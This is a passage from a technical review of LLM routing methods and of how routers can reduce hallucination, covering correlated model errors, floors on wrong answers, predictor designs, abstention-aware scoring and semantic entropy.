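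Chen graded answers only as right or wrong, so these figures measure correctness. The mathematics and programming results also reflect reasoning more than memory, but a test of factual recall gives a similar β. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open-weight models 8,640 French quiz questions with four options each. All 30 models were wrong on 362 of them, or 4.2%. If every model had guessed at random, they would all have been wrong on between one and two questions on average. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain these failures, and something about the questions or the training data must have led the models to choose wrong options.

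A law test suggests that a high ceiling on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of accuracy in free text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%, so β was 1.6%. On separate questions that required written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and about half of the legal rules that the models cited were the wrong ones or did not exist. A router could nearly eliminate errors on the multiple-choice questions, but a lawyer is more likely to ask for written answers.

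### When models give the same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, they may give different wrong answers or the same one. This makes no difference to the oracle, which has no correct answer to choose in either case, but it matters a great deal for a system that compares answers, because two identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate these effects. Among the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer is the product

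$$J \times E,$$

where $J$ is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is, and $E$ is the chance that their answers match, given that both are wrong. In the two-model example with ρ = 0.5, $J$ is 19.5/40.5, or 48%. Only $J$ limits a router. A study that reports only $E$ cannot reveal how high the ceiling is, although a high $E$ does suggest that the models' errors have a common cause.

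Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured $E$ on two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair on Helm, with one model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

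Kim, Garg and colleagues then examined which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Pairs of similar size also agreed more. So did pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for the other factors, which makes it harder to assemble a pool of strong models that make different mistakes. However, accurate models may agree more because they rule out the implausible options and choose the same plausible wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

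Models fail some of the same multiple-choice questions because of where the correct answer is placed, rather than because they lack knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct answer, not the content of the question. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, caused much of this pattern by answering "A" 81% of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions, little of the pattern remained. A router trained on the original results might learn to exploit a model's bias toward one letter, which would be useless for questions without options.

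Models share some errors when they invent software package names, but many of the names come from only one model. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined six models writing code in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. The models often treated a real part of Rust's standard library as a separate crate, and 55% of these mistakes appeared in more than one model. They may reflect a common misunderstanding of how Rust organises code. Of the invented names that did not come from an existing part of Rust, only 25% appeared in more than one model. These percentages compare lists of names across all prompts, so they do not measure how often every model failed on the same prompt. Switching between two models does not help if both invent packages for the same request, even if the names differ.

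### Whether to mix model families

An obvious way to build a pool with different weaknesses is to choose models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. The models judged whether fixed claims were true rather than writing answers. The researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. False agreement follows the two-model formula above, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the shares of false claims that each model accepts.

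The models' judgements were mostly read with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Errors were less alike when the models came from different families. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With another, it was 0.42 and 0.35. But mixing families changed false agreement little, lowering it from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with the first type of probe and raising it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

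The formula explains how this can happen. Lower correlation shrinks only the second term, and weaker models increase the first. Two of the five families had only one model each, so these models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues restricted the comparison to the other three families, the difference in accuracy disappeared. The average correlation still fell with the first type of probe, from 0.36 to 0.30. For two models that each accept about 21% of false claims, a fall of that size reduces false agreement by

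$$0.07 \times 0.21 \times 0.79 \approx 0.012,$$

or a little over one point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which particular models are in the pool matters far more than whether they come from the same family. Anyone choosing a pool would do better to measure joint failures on questions like their own than to pick one model from each company.

If that is impractical, comparing the models' writing may hint at which models share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' replies shrank when compressed together, since replies with similar structure compress better together. After removing the effects of length and character frequency, they found that pairs with less similar replies shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22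 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation is with the product $J \times E$, so some of it may come from models giving different wrong answers, which would not help a router.

### A floor on wrong answers

The ceiling 1 − β counts both abstentions and false answers as failures, but an analysis of hallucination has to separate them. The following extension is derived here, not taken from Chen or the other studies.

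On each question, a model is right, is wrong, or abstains. Let ω be the share of questions on which every model gives a wrong answer and none abstains. A system that must return one model's reply is bound to give a wrong answer on all of these, so

$$\text{wrong-answer rate} \ge \omega.$$

On every other question, at least one model is right or abstains, so a perfect router can avoid a false answer. Every question that counts towards ω also counts towards β, so ω can't be larger than β. The difference β − ω is the share of questions on which no model is right but at least one abstains.

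The same perfect router can reach both limits. For each question, it chooses a model that answers correctly if there is one, and otherwise a model that abstains if there is one. It is right on 1 − β of the questions, is wrong on ω, and abstains on the rest.

Suppose model A usually guesses and model B is cautious. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 45, only A is right on 15, and only B is right on 5. Neither is right on the other 35. Of these, both give wrong answers on 8, A guesses wrongly while B abstains on 25, and both abstain on 2. So β, the share of questions neither model gets right, is 35%, and ω, the share both answer wrongly, is 8%.

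| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Always B | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Perfect router | 65 | 8 | 27 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 |

(A is wrong on 38 questions because it also misses the 5 that only B gets right. B is wrong on 2 of the 15 that only A gets right and abstains on the other 13.)

The perfect router is only five points more accurate than A, the best single model, but it removes 30 of A's 38 wrong answers, mostly by choosing B when B abstains. Using B for every question would remove 28 of them without a router, so the router's main advantage over B is that it answers 15 more questions correctly.

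If the system is allowed to abstain on its own, as in the last row, the floor drops to zero. Any claim that routing reduces hallucination therefore needs to include the share of questions answered correctly.

Measuring ω requires per-question results that separate wrong answers from abstentions, and few studies publish them. In the experiment with impossible programming requests, all 17 models hallucinated on 11 of the 270 requests, so ω was about 4%. ω can be much higher for small pools and obscure facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave an incorrect title, so that question counts towards both β and ω.

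The closest figures for leading models come from comparing pairs of models. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) asked 17 models 827 questions in Arabic and had people label the replies. They did not count "I don't know" or a cautious wrong answer as a hallucination. Claude Opus 4 hallucinated by stating something false on 33% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 36%. The questions on which the two models did this overlapped by 62%. If their hallucinations had been independent, the overlap would have been at most about 36% under any common definition of overlap. Pairs within the Qwen, Grok and DeepSeek families overlapped by 66% to 70%.

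GPT-5's overlap with other models was often below 35%, but this may not mean it would be a good partner for them. It had the lowest hallucination rate, 25%, and a small set of errors can't cover much of a large one, so the low overlap may reflect how seldom it hallucinated more than different gaps in its knowledge. Alansari and Luqman also chose many of the questions because those questions had made models hallucinate, so the overlaps are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

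Published averages put limits on ω even without results for each question. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong-answer rate is about 5%, so ω for a pool of Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 is between 0 and 5%. A perfect router between them would be right at least as often as Fable, the more accurate of the two. Compared with always using Carbon, it would give at least nine more right answers per 100 questions, but at most five fewer wrong ones.

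## How a router predicts which model to use

Unlike the perfect router in the previous examples, which chose among already graded answers, a real router chooses before any model has answered, so it has to predict how well each one would do. Most routers learn to do so from a record of how the same models handled earlier prompts.

### Building the record

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that automates this work. The library collects prompts from existing benchmarks and divides them into a training set and a test set. It sends each prompt to every model in the pool, 18 in the paper's experiments, and saves the answers. It grades each answer and calculates its price from the number of tokens, the word fragments providers charge by. The result is a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each model, and a score and a price in every cell.

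The router learns about quality only from these grades. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router for tool calls, in which a model must name a software function and supply its exact arguments. They graded 155,611 outputs from GPT-5.3-chat with two checkers. An older checker, written for one benchmark, accepted 35% of them, while their own accepted 86%. The older checker rejected, for example, lists whose items came in a different order, even when the order did not matter. A router trained on its grades might have learned more about formatting than about which model makes the right call.

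Because open-ended prompts often have no reference answer, *CARGO* (Barrak, Fourati and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare answers in pairs. The models in the pool (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perplexity's Sonar) also served as judges, with the authorship of each answer hidden. A judge gave one point to the better answer, or half a point to each in a tie, and a model's total became its score on that prompt. The judges' rankings agreed well with the choices of two human reviewers, but the judges weighed clarity, accuracy and completeness together. A full and fluent answer with one invented date could therefore beat a shorter answer that was entirely true, without the score showing the error.

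Grades also depend partly on chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Agarwal and colleagues ran an earlier set of models 20 times, between 78% and 90% of each model's outcomes were the same in every run. The rest varied between runs, so a router trained on a single run learns partly from chance results.

Next, a small language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some routers instead use a short list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the prompt requires several steps of reasoning. The router can't use any information about the prompt that these lists leave out. The encoder in *Switchcraft* reads at most 512 tokens, so the program gives it the user's latest message first, then the names of the available tools, and then as much of the earlier conversation as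 fits.

### The selection rule

A predictor fitted to this record estimates, for a new prompt $q$ and each model $M$, a quality score $\hat{s}(q,M)$ and a cost $\hat{c}(q,M)$. The usual rule then picks

$$R(q) = \arg\max_M \; \big[\hat{s}(q,M) - \lambda\,\hat{c}(q,M)\big].$$

The number λ sets how much quality the operator would give up to save a unit of money. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost, and as λ rises it sends more prompts to cheaper models. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* that a rule of this form is optimal for a given average budget under mild conditions, if the predictions are exact and λ has the right value. In practice, most of the difficulty comes from errors in the predictions.

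Some routers use a threshold instead. The one in *Switchcraft* picks the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success is high enough, or the model most likely to succeed if none qualifies. This works only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning a model with a predicted 70% chance succeeds about 70% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each model on prompts they held back from training. They also estimate cost from each model's past bills rather than its price per token, because a model with a low price can write so much that it costs more.

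### One prompt through a nearest-neighbour router

A nearest-neighbour router needs no training, only the record of past prompts and results. Suppose a pool has a small model and a large one, and a user asks when a canal opened. The router computes the prompt's embedding, compares it with every stored embedding, and retrieves the 20 most similar prompts, which might be questions about the dates of other canals, bridges and railways. In the record, the small model answered 12 of these correctly and the large one 15, so their predicted scores are 0.60 and 0.75. Their average costs were 0.2 and 1.2 cents per prompt.

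| λ (per cent of a dollar spent) | Small model | Large model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Large |
| 0.05 | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.75 − 0.06 = 0.69 | Large |
| 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56 | 0.75 − 0.24 = 0.51 | Small |

The large model costs one cent more and scores 0.15 higher, so the choice changes at λ = 0.15.

With only 20 neighbours, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the large model's lead could easily be luck. Using 200 neighbours would cut the error to about 3 points, but many of them would be less similar to the question. Varangot-Reille and colleagues report that routers using a single neighbour often do worse than choosing a model at random.

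The method assumes that prompts with similar meanings tend to suit the same models. Li (2025) calls this locality in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* and argues that it holds well enough for a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour router to compete with much more complex ones. It may hold less well for hallucination. "When was Marie Curie born?" and the same question about a little-known engineer are alike in wording and subject, but under Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts, models should answer the first correctly and guess the second. If the embedding puts the two questions close together, the router averages results across both kinds of question, which hides the difference in hallucination risk.

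### What other predictors learn

A cluster router sorts the training prompts into groups and stores each model's average score in each group. For a new prompt, it finds the nearest group and uses that group's averages. This is fast, and large groups make the averages less noisy, but the router treats all prompts in a group alike. A router can also use a classifier to assign each prompt to a named subject, such as law or mathematics. This design has trouble with prompts that fit no subject. Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite one such system whose accuracy was 77–97% in its specialised subjects but as low as 53% on prompts labelled "other".

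Per-model classifiers learn to predict each model's chance of success from the prompt. The simplest takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the prompt's embedding, with different weights for each model. Agarwal and colleagues instead retrained a whole 67-million-parameter encoder on about 78,000 prompts, with one output for each of their eight models. Such a classifier can in principle pick up patterns that similarity misses, such as one model failing whenever a request involves many tools.

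These classifiers seem to learn mainly which models are strong overall. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, looked at prompts that only a few models in a pool of nine could answer. The models with the right answers were spread fairly evenly across the pool, but routers still chose the strongest overall model about as often as they did on all prompts. Nearest-neighbour routers did the same. In the notation used earlier for hallucination, the routers had learned the average difference between models, $\alpha_m$, but little of the prompt-specific difference, $\gamma_{mq}$, that would let them beat the single best model.

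#### Human preferences

Routers can also learn from people's preferences. *RouteLLM* (2024), an early and influential example, chose between GPT-4 and the smaller Mixtral-8x7B, both now long outdated. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), its training data came from 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies, and 120,000 synthetic examples. One of its four predictors uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $r$ and sets the probability that the large model wins to

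$$P(\text{large wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{large}} - r_{\text{small}})}}.$$

The predictor re-estimates the models' strengths for each prompt, giving more weight to votes on similar prompts. If the large model's chance of winning exceeds a threshold, the router sends the prompt to that model.

Votes need no reference answers, but they record which reply a person liked, which may not be the correct one. Someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer and may well prefer a convincing falsehood to "I don't know". A router trained on votes could therefore learn to choose the model that guesses. Votes are also noisy, which Varangot-Reille and colleagues mention as a possible reason RouteLLM barely beat random choice in one later test.

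#### Ability and difficulty

Item-response models come from educational testing, where examiners use them to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest version, model $M$ has ability $\theta_M$, prompt $q$ has difficulty $b_q$, and

$$P(M \text{ is correct on } q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_M - b_q)}}.$$

For a new prompt, the router predicts the difficulty from the embedding. Suppose model A has ability 1 and model B has ability 0.

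| Difficulty of the prompt | A correct | B correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 0 (moderate) | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 3 (hard) | 12% | 5% | 7 points |

A is ahead at every difficulty, so at λ = 0 the router always chooses A, the single best model. Predicting difficulty helps only to save money, by sending B the prompts where the gap is small. These include hard prompts that both models usually get wrong, where B may add false answers if it guesses and A would have declined.

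Designers can let the ranking of models vary from prompt to prompt by giving each model several abilities, such as mathematics and law, and weighting them differently for each prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tested a router of this kind that predicts success from the prompt's embedding and a short description of each model. Estimating more abilities requires more labels.

#### Contrastive training

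Contrastive training represents each prompt and model as a list of numbers, called an embedding, in a shared space. It moves a prompt's embedding towards those of the models that answered it correctly and away from those of the models that failed. The router then sends a new prompt to the model with the nearest embedding. *RouterDC*, a 2024 router described by Varangot-Reille and colleagues, works this way.

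The method learns which models do better than others on a prompt, but prompts on which every model succeeds or every model fails provide no such contrast. Closeness also doesn't indicate whether the nearest model has a 90% or a 20% chance of being right, so a designer has no obvious way to subtract cost from it or decide when to abstain. That may help explain why, in Feng and colleagues' tests, RouterDC ranked first on general tasks when only quality counted but tenth of eleven when cost counted most.

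#### A language model as the router

The router can itself be a language model that reads the prompt and a description of each candidate, then picks one. This is easy to set up because it requires no record of past answers, but the descriptions contain little evidence about how a model will do on a particular prompt. Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 routed prompts no better than a much smaller classifier trained for the task.

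A language model that hasn't been trained for routing may also improve results mainly by using more tokens. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose among ways for models to work together on reasoning problems, rather than among models. The system solved 74% of the problems with an average of 71,300 tokens, compared with 56% and 18,200 tokens for the baseline. Adding the numerical cost of each option and some examples to the prompt raised the system's figures to 78% and 88,600 tokens.

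Other researchers train the language model through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different choices and gets a numerical reward for each result. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a model that can call several others in turn before it answers, and rewards it for the right format, the final outcome and low cost. A router trained this way learns to improve only what the reward measures.

#### Bandits that learn in use

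A router can also learn while people use it, which statisticians call a bandit problem. The router calls a model, observes a reward such as a user's rating, and updates its estimate of that model's reward. It usually picks the model with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another in case the estimates are wrong. A contextual bandit also uses the prompt to estimate each model's reward. Simpler versions keep one estimate per model for all prompts, so they eventually settle on a single model for every prompt.

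A bandit can adapt to new kinds of prompts without a prepared set of labels. However, it learns only about the model it called, and its experiments give some users worse answers. It also depends on quick, accurate feedback. Wrong code may fail within seconds, but a reader may never notice an invented date in a biography, and a bandit rewarded by ratings would then count that answer as a success. Attackers can also steer it with false ratings.

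### When a wrong answer is worse than no answer

All these predictors can use grades that record only whether an answer was correct. To reduce hallucination without simply abstaining on everything, a router needs three predictions for each model, namely its chances of answering correctly, answering wrongly and abstaining. The selection rule becomes

$$R(q) = \arg\max_M \; \big[P(\text{correct}) - k\,P(\text{wrong}) - \lambda\,\hat{c}(q,M)\big],$$

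where $k$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. It plays the same part as $L$ in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, and an abstention again counts as zero.

The router can make these predictions from the 20 neighbours in the canal example. Suppose 2 of the small model's 8 failures were wrong answers and 6 were abstentions, while all 5 of the large model's failures were wrong answers. The small model then answers 60% of the neighbours correctly and 10% wrongly, and abstains on 30%. The large model answers 75% correctly and 25% wrongly. At λ = 0 their scores are $0.60 - 0.10k$ and $0.75 - 0.25k$.

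| Penalty $k$ | Small model | Large model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Large |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.625 | Large |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | Small |

The large model scores higher if $k$ is below 1, and the small one if $k$ is above 1. If the system can decline without calling any model, declining scores zero. The large model's score falls to zero at $k = 3$, and the small model's at $k = 6$.

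Adding the penalty to a router that predicts only correctness would not work. Such a router has to treat every answer that isn't correct as wrong, so $P(\text{wrong})$ becomes $1 - P(\text{correct})$ and the score becomes

$$(1+k)\,P(\text{correct}) - k - \lambda\,\hat{c}(q,M).$$

At λ = 0, the router picks the model most likely to be correct, whatever the penalty. At any higher λ, raising $k$ makes correctness count more relative to cost, so the router sends more prompts to the large model. In this example, that would raise the wrong-answer rate, which is the opposite of what the operator wanted.

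The three-way rule has the same theoretical support as the usual one, because Jitkrittum and colleagues' proof covers any measure of loss. If a correct answer has a loss of 0, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer $1+k$, the expected loss is

$$P(\text{abstain}) + (1+k)\,P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{correct}) + k\,P(\text{wrong}),$$

and making this as small as possible is the same as making the score as large as possible.

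An operator could set $k$ from the dollar costs of errors and abstentions. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) proposes putting a dollar price on an error, an abstention and a delay, though it uses these prices to compare models and cascades rather than to train a router. If an abstention costs $2 because an employee has to look up the answer, and an error costs $20, then $1 + k = 20/2$ and $k = 9$. The small model's expected loss is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 2.60$ dollars and the large model's is $5. Declining at once costs $2, so the system should decline, even though the small model gives six right answers for every wrong one.

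Most of the methods described above could accommodate this change. Nearest-neighbour and cluster routers would count three outcomes instead of one, and a classifier would have three outputs for each model. Developers would have to regrade the models' answers, but if they had saved them, they wouldn't have to run the models again. AA-Omniscience's prompts include an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A router trained on runs with this instruction may overestimate how often the same models will abstain when users' prompts don't include it.

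### How close published routers come

No published router appears to train on separate labels for correct, wrong and abstained answers. Rewards in two recent papers don't make this distinction. *MedRouter* (2026) selects specialist medical models whose replies a general model reads before answering. Its reward is 1 if the answer is right only with the specialists' help, 0.5 if it is right with or without their help, −0.5 if their replies turn a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if it is wrong either way. This discourages harmful advice but has no separate value for "I don't know". *ReCal* (2026) rewards overlap with the reference answer, correct format, efficiency and balanced use of the models.

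The router in *Switchcraft* can abstain from calling any model. It grades each model's tool calls as correct or incorrect, then uses the models' predicted chances of success to estimate the probability that they will all fail. If this probability is high enough, the router abstains and returns the request to the agent, the program that issued it. The agent can then ask the user for clarification or call the most expensive model anyway.

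All eight models failed on 14.3% of the test requests, which is the pool's all-wrong rate β. The router was right on 78.3% of requests and abstained on 9%, leaving about 13% that got an incorrect call. GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model, was right on 75.6% and wrong on about 24%. The router's error rate was therefore about 12 points lower, with about 9 points coming from abstaining and only about 3 from choosing a better model. Nearly all the abstentions were on requests that no model in the pool could handle, so most of the 9 points would disappear if the agent sent those requests to the most expensive model anyway.

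These figures measure whether tool calls are correct. An incorrect call can contain a hallucination, such as an invented share price in an order to buy stock, but it can also be an ordinary mistake. The router was trained on labels that do not distinguish a cautious model's failures from those of a model that guesses, so it cannot select the cautious model on that basis.

Researchers have used three-way rewards to train models that answer questions. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025), an entry in a contest that subtracted a point for each wrong answer, uses a reward of $+k$ for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so a larger $k$ favours answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains several versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the version trained with no penalty correctly answered a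 third of the problems that a more cautious version declined to answer. It still scored below zero on those problems under the cautious version's penalty, so abstaining was the better policy. A router could use similar scores to choose between such versions, but it would have to predict each one's outcome.

### Adding a model to the pool

New models appear often, so a router with a fixed pool soon becomes outdated. A per-model classifier has no output for a new model, so its developer has to add one and train it. *Federate the Router* (2026) explains that developers of nearest-neighbour and cluster routers can add a new model by updating the stored results, without retraining the router.

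Jitkrittum and colleagues designed a method around this advantage. They divide prompts into clusters once and keep a small set of labelled prompts. To add a new model, they run it on the labelled prompts and record its error rate in each cluster. The router represents each model by its list of error rates and can compare the new model directly with the others. They used this method to route among more than 30 models that were absent from training.

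Suppose there are 20 clusters with 50 labelled prompts each. Adding a model then takes 1,000 answers and 1,000 grades. If the model is wrong on 30% of a cluster, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 6.5 \text{ points},$$

so the router could easily misjudge a gap of five points between two models. A router that also predicts wrong answers and abstentions has the same problem with rarer events. If a model gives wrong answers to 5% of prompts, only two or three of the 50 will show it.

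Building a record for a large pool is much more expensive. Varangot-Reille and colleagues estimate that a benchmark with 112 models and roughly 16,000 questions required about 1.8 million graded answers. Each new prompt adds 112 more. Many of the models may not be worth the expense, since removing the 30% with redundant performance did not change the router's results. A redundant model may still be worth keeping if it is cheaper or abstains where the others guess.

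Adding models can also make a router worse at deciding when to abstain. *ADAPT* (2026) sends requests to specialist services and uses a fallback when no specialist seems suitable. Its threshold changes with the number of specialists, based on observations of irrelevant requests as the pool grew. One likely reason this is needed is that, with more candidates, the best match for an irrelevant request tends to look better by chance, so a threshold set for 10 specialists could let through too many requests when there are 100.

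### Prompts unlike the training set

A router's predictions are least reliable for prompts unlike those in its training set. IBM researchers trained a router on benchmark results, but such routers may be less accurate on unfamiliar queries, according to IBM Research's *An air traffic controller for LLMs*. Benchmarks contain many exam questions and mathematics problems, while people at work may paste in a contract or ask about a colleague. The IBM researchers got better results by training on data closer to the intended task.

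The failure can be hard to notice because a nearest-neighbour router always finds 20 neighbours, even if none is related to the prompt, and a classifier always produces a probability. A designer can make the router check the distance to the nearest neighbours and use the single best model, or a more cautious one, when they are too far away. Li reports that simple methods hold up better than complex ones on unfamiliar prompts. Varangot-Reille and colleagues likewise describe classifiers of individual prompts that beat subject-based routing on familiar data but lost accuracy on new kinds of data.

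Agarwal and colleagues tested their router on Glaive, a benchmark they had kept out of training. The router matched or outperformed every individual model and cost between a fifth and a seventh as much as the strongest ones. This is encouraging, but Glaive also consists of tool calls, and all eight models succeeded on 74% of its requests. The router could not lose accuracy on those requests whichever model it chose, so the test is weaker evidence of how it would handle harder or more unusual prompts.

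Unfamiliar prompts are a particular concern for hallucination because models are most likely to invent facts about obscure subjects, and the router's training set is likely to have the fewest examples of them. For a prompt requesting a biography of Martin Monperrus, the router would probably find that the nearest neighbours were requests for biographies of famous people. The grades on those prompts would favour models that write full, confident biographies, and one of those models might invent awards for him. To choose better, the router needs some sign that a model lacks the requested facts.

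## Predicting hallucination before the model answers

Researchers have built routers based on each of three possible signs that a model lacks a fact: the wording of the prompt, how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, and the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt.

### Judging the prompt by its wording

HalluciBot, an early system from J.P. Morgan, uses only the prompt's text. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword each one in five ways. The model then answered the original question and all five rewordings. If any answer failed to match the reference, they labelled the question as prone to hallucination. They trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, to predict this label from the question and a tag indicating whether GPT-3.5-turbo would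 receive a source passage, a list of options, or neither.

The classifier was right on 69.5% of test questions. Of the questions it flagged, 70.3% should have been flagged, and it flagged 82.6% of all the questions that should have been. Those two figures combine into an F1 score of 76.0%. However, 59% of the test questions should have been flagged, so a program that flagged every question would have been right on 59% of them, with an F1 score of about 74%. About 94% of the test questions were multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier works on free text.

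The label is also broad. A question with one wrong answer out of six gets the same label as a question with six, and "I don't know" would count as a hallucination because it doesn't match the reference. HalluciBot therefore predicts whether GPT-3.5-turbo will fail on a question at least once in six answers, which is closer to predicting correctness than hallucination.

In Watson and colleagues' version of routing, the model stays the same, but the system can retrieve a source passage when the classifier flags a question that came without one. For 948 such questions, changing the tag to indicate that a passage was provided reversed 60% of the classifier's predictions. But the classifier reads only the question and the tag, so this result does not establish that GPT-3.5-turbo would have answered those questions correctly.

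Several of the same researchers later tried changing the prompt. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a bandit to choose among five ways of rewording a question for GPT-4o. Average accuracy across 16 test settings rose from 68.1% to 76.6%, while using the same kind of rewording for every question gave at most 68.2%. A router that sends GPT-4o's difficult prompts to another model should therefore have to improve accuracy more than rewording does.

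### Semantic entropy

A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing often changes its answer. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers to one prompt differ in meaning, and high values suggest guessing. To compute it, a program samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1869" and "It opened in 1869" count as one. If $p(c \mid q)$ is the probability that an answer to prompt $q$ falls in group $c$, then

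$$SE(q) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\,\ln p(c \mid q).$$

Suppose a model answers a question about a canal's opening ten times. Seven answers give 1869, two give 1859 and one gives 1871. Using these shares as the probabilities,

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80.$$

If all ten answers agreed, the value would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be 2.30.

The Confidence-Driven LLM Router uses semantic entropy to label its training data. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues, 2025) gives the router's formula, which differs slightly from the one above. It averages $-\ln p(c \mid q)$ over the groups without weighting them by size, so a single stray answer has a large effect.

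| How ten answers divide by meaning | Weighted by group size | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 different answers | 2.30 | 2.30 |

If each group's share of the answers is used as its probability, the unweighted version rates a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten as less certain than one whose answers are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues use the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, so their values would differ, but the formula still weights small and large groups equally.

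They calculated the entropy of GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B, the same pair that RouteLLM used, on about 12,200 factual questions and arithmetic word problems. They labelled the model with the lower entropy as the winner if the two values differed by more than a set proportion, and recorded a tie otherwise. They then trained four kinds of predictor to choose a model from the prompt's embedding. The router doesn't sample any answers when in use, and its labels don't require reference answers or human votes.

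The main tests counted how many prompts each router had to send to GPT-4 to gain half of GPT-4's advantage over Mixtral, so lower figures are better. The comparisons were RouteLLM; TO-Router, which was trained on benchmark accuracy; and a random-mix baseline, which picks between the two models by chance.

| Test | Random mix | Best earlier router | Best of the four entropy-trained predictors | Worst of the four |
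|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 51% | 49% | 27% | 61% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 49% | 46% | 42% | 50% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 50% | 44% | 38% | 57% |

On each test, the best predictor did well and the worst did worse than chance, but no predictor was best on all three. Anyone choosing one beforehand could expect a smaller gain than the best column shows. The advantage also shrinks when the target is 80% of the gain. At that target on MMLU, the entropy-trained router needed GPT-4 for 73.9% of prompts, compared with 74.2% for the best earlier router. Zhang and colleagues report no hallucination rate, and two of their three tests consist of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

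Semantic entropy also fails when a model is confidently wrong. In the canal example, suppose the correct year is 1869 and the ten answers above came from the large model. If the small model answers "1859" all ten times, its entropy is 0, lower than the large model's 0.80. The small model becomes the winner, and the router learns to send it similar questions even though all ten of its answers were wrong.

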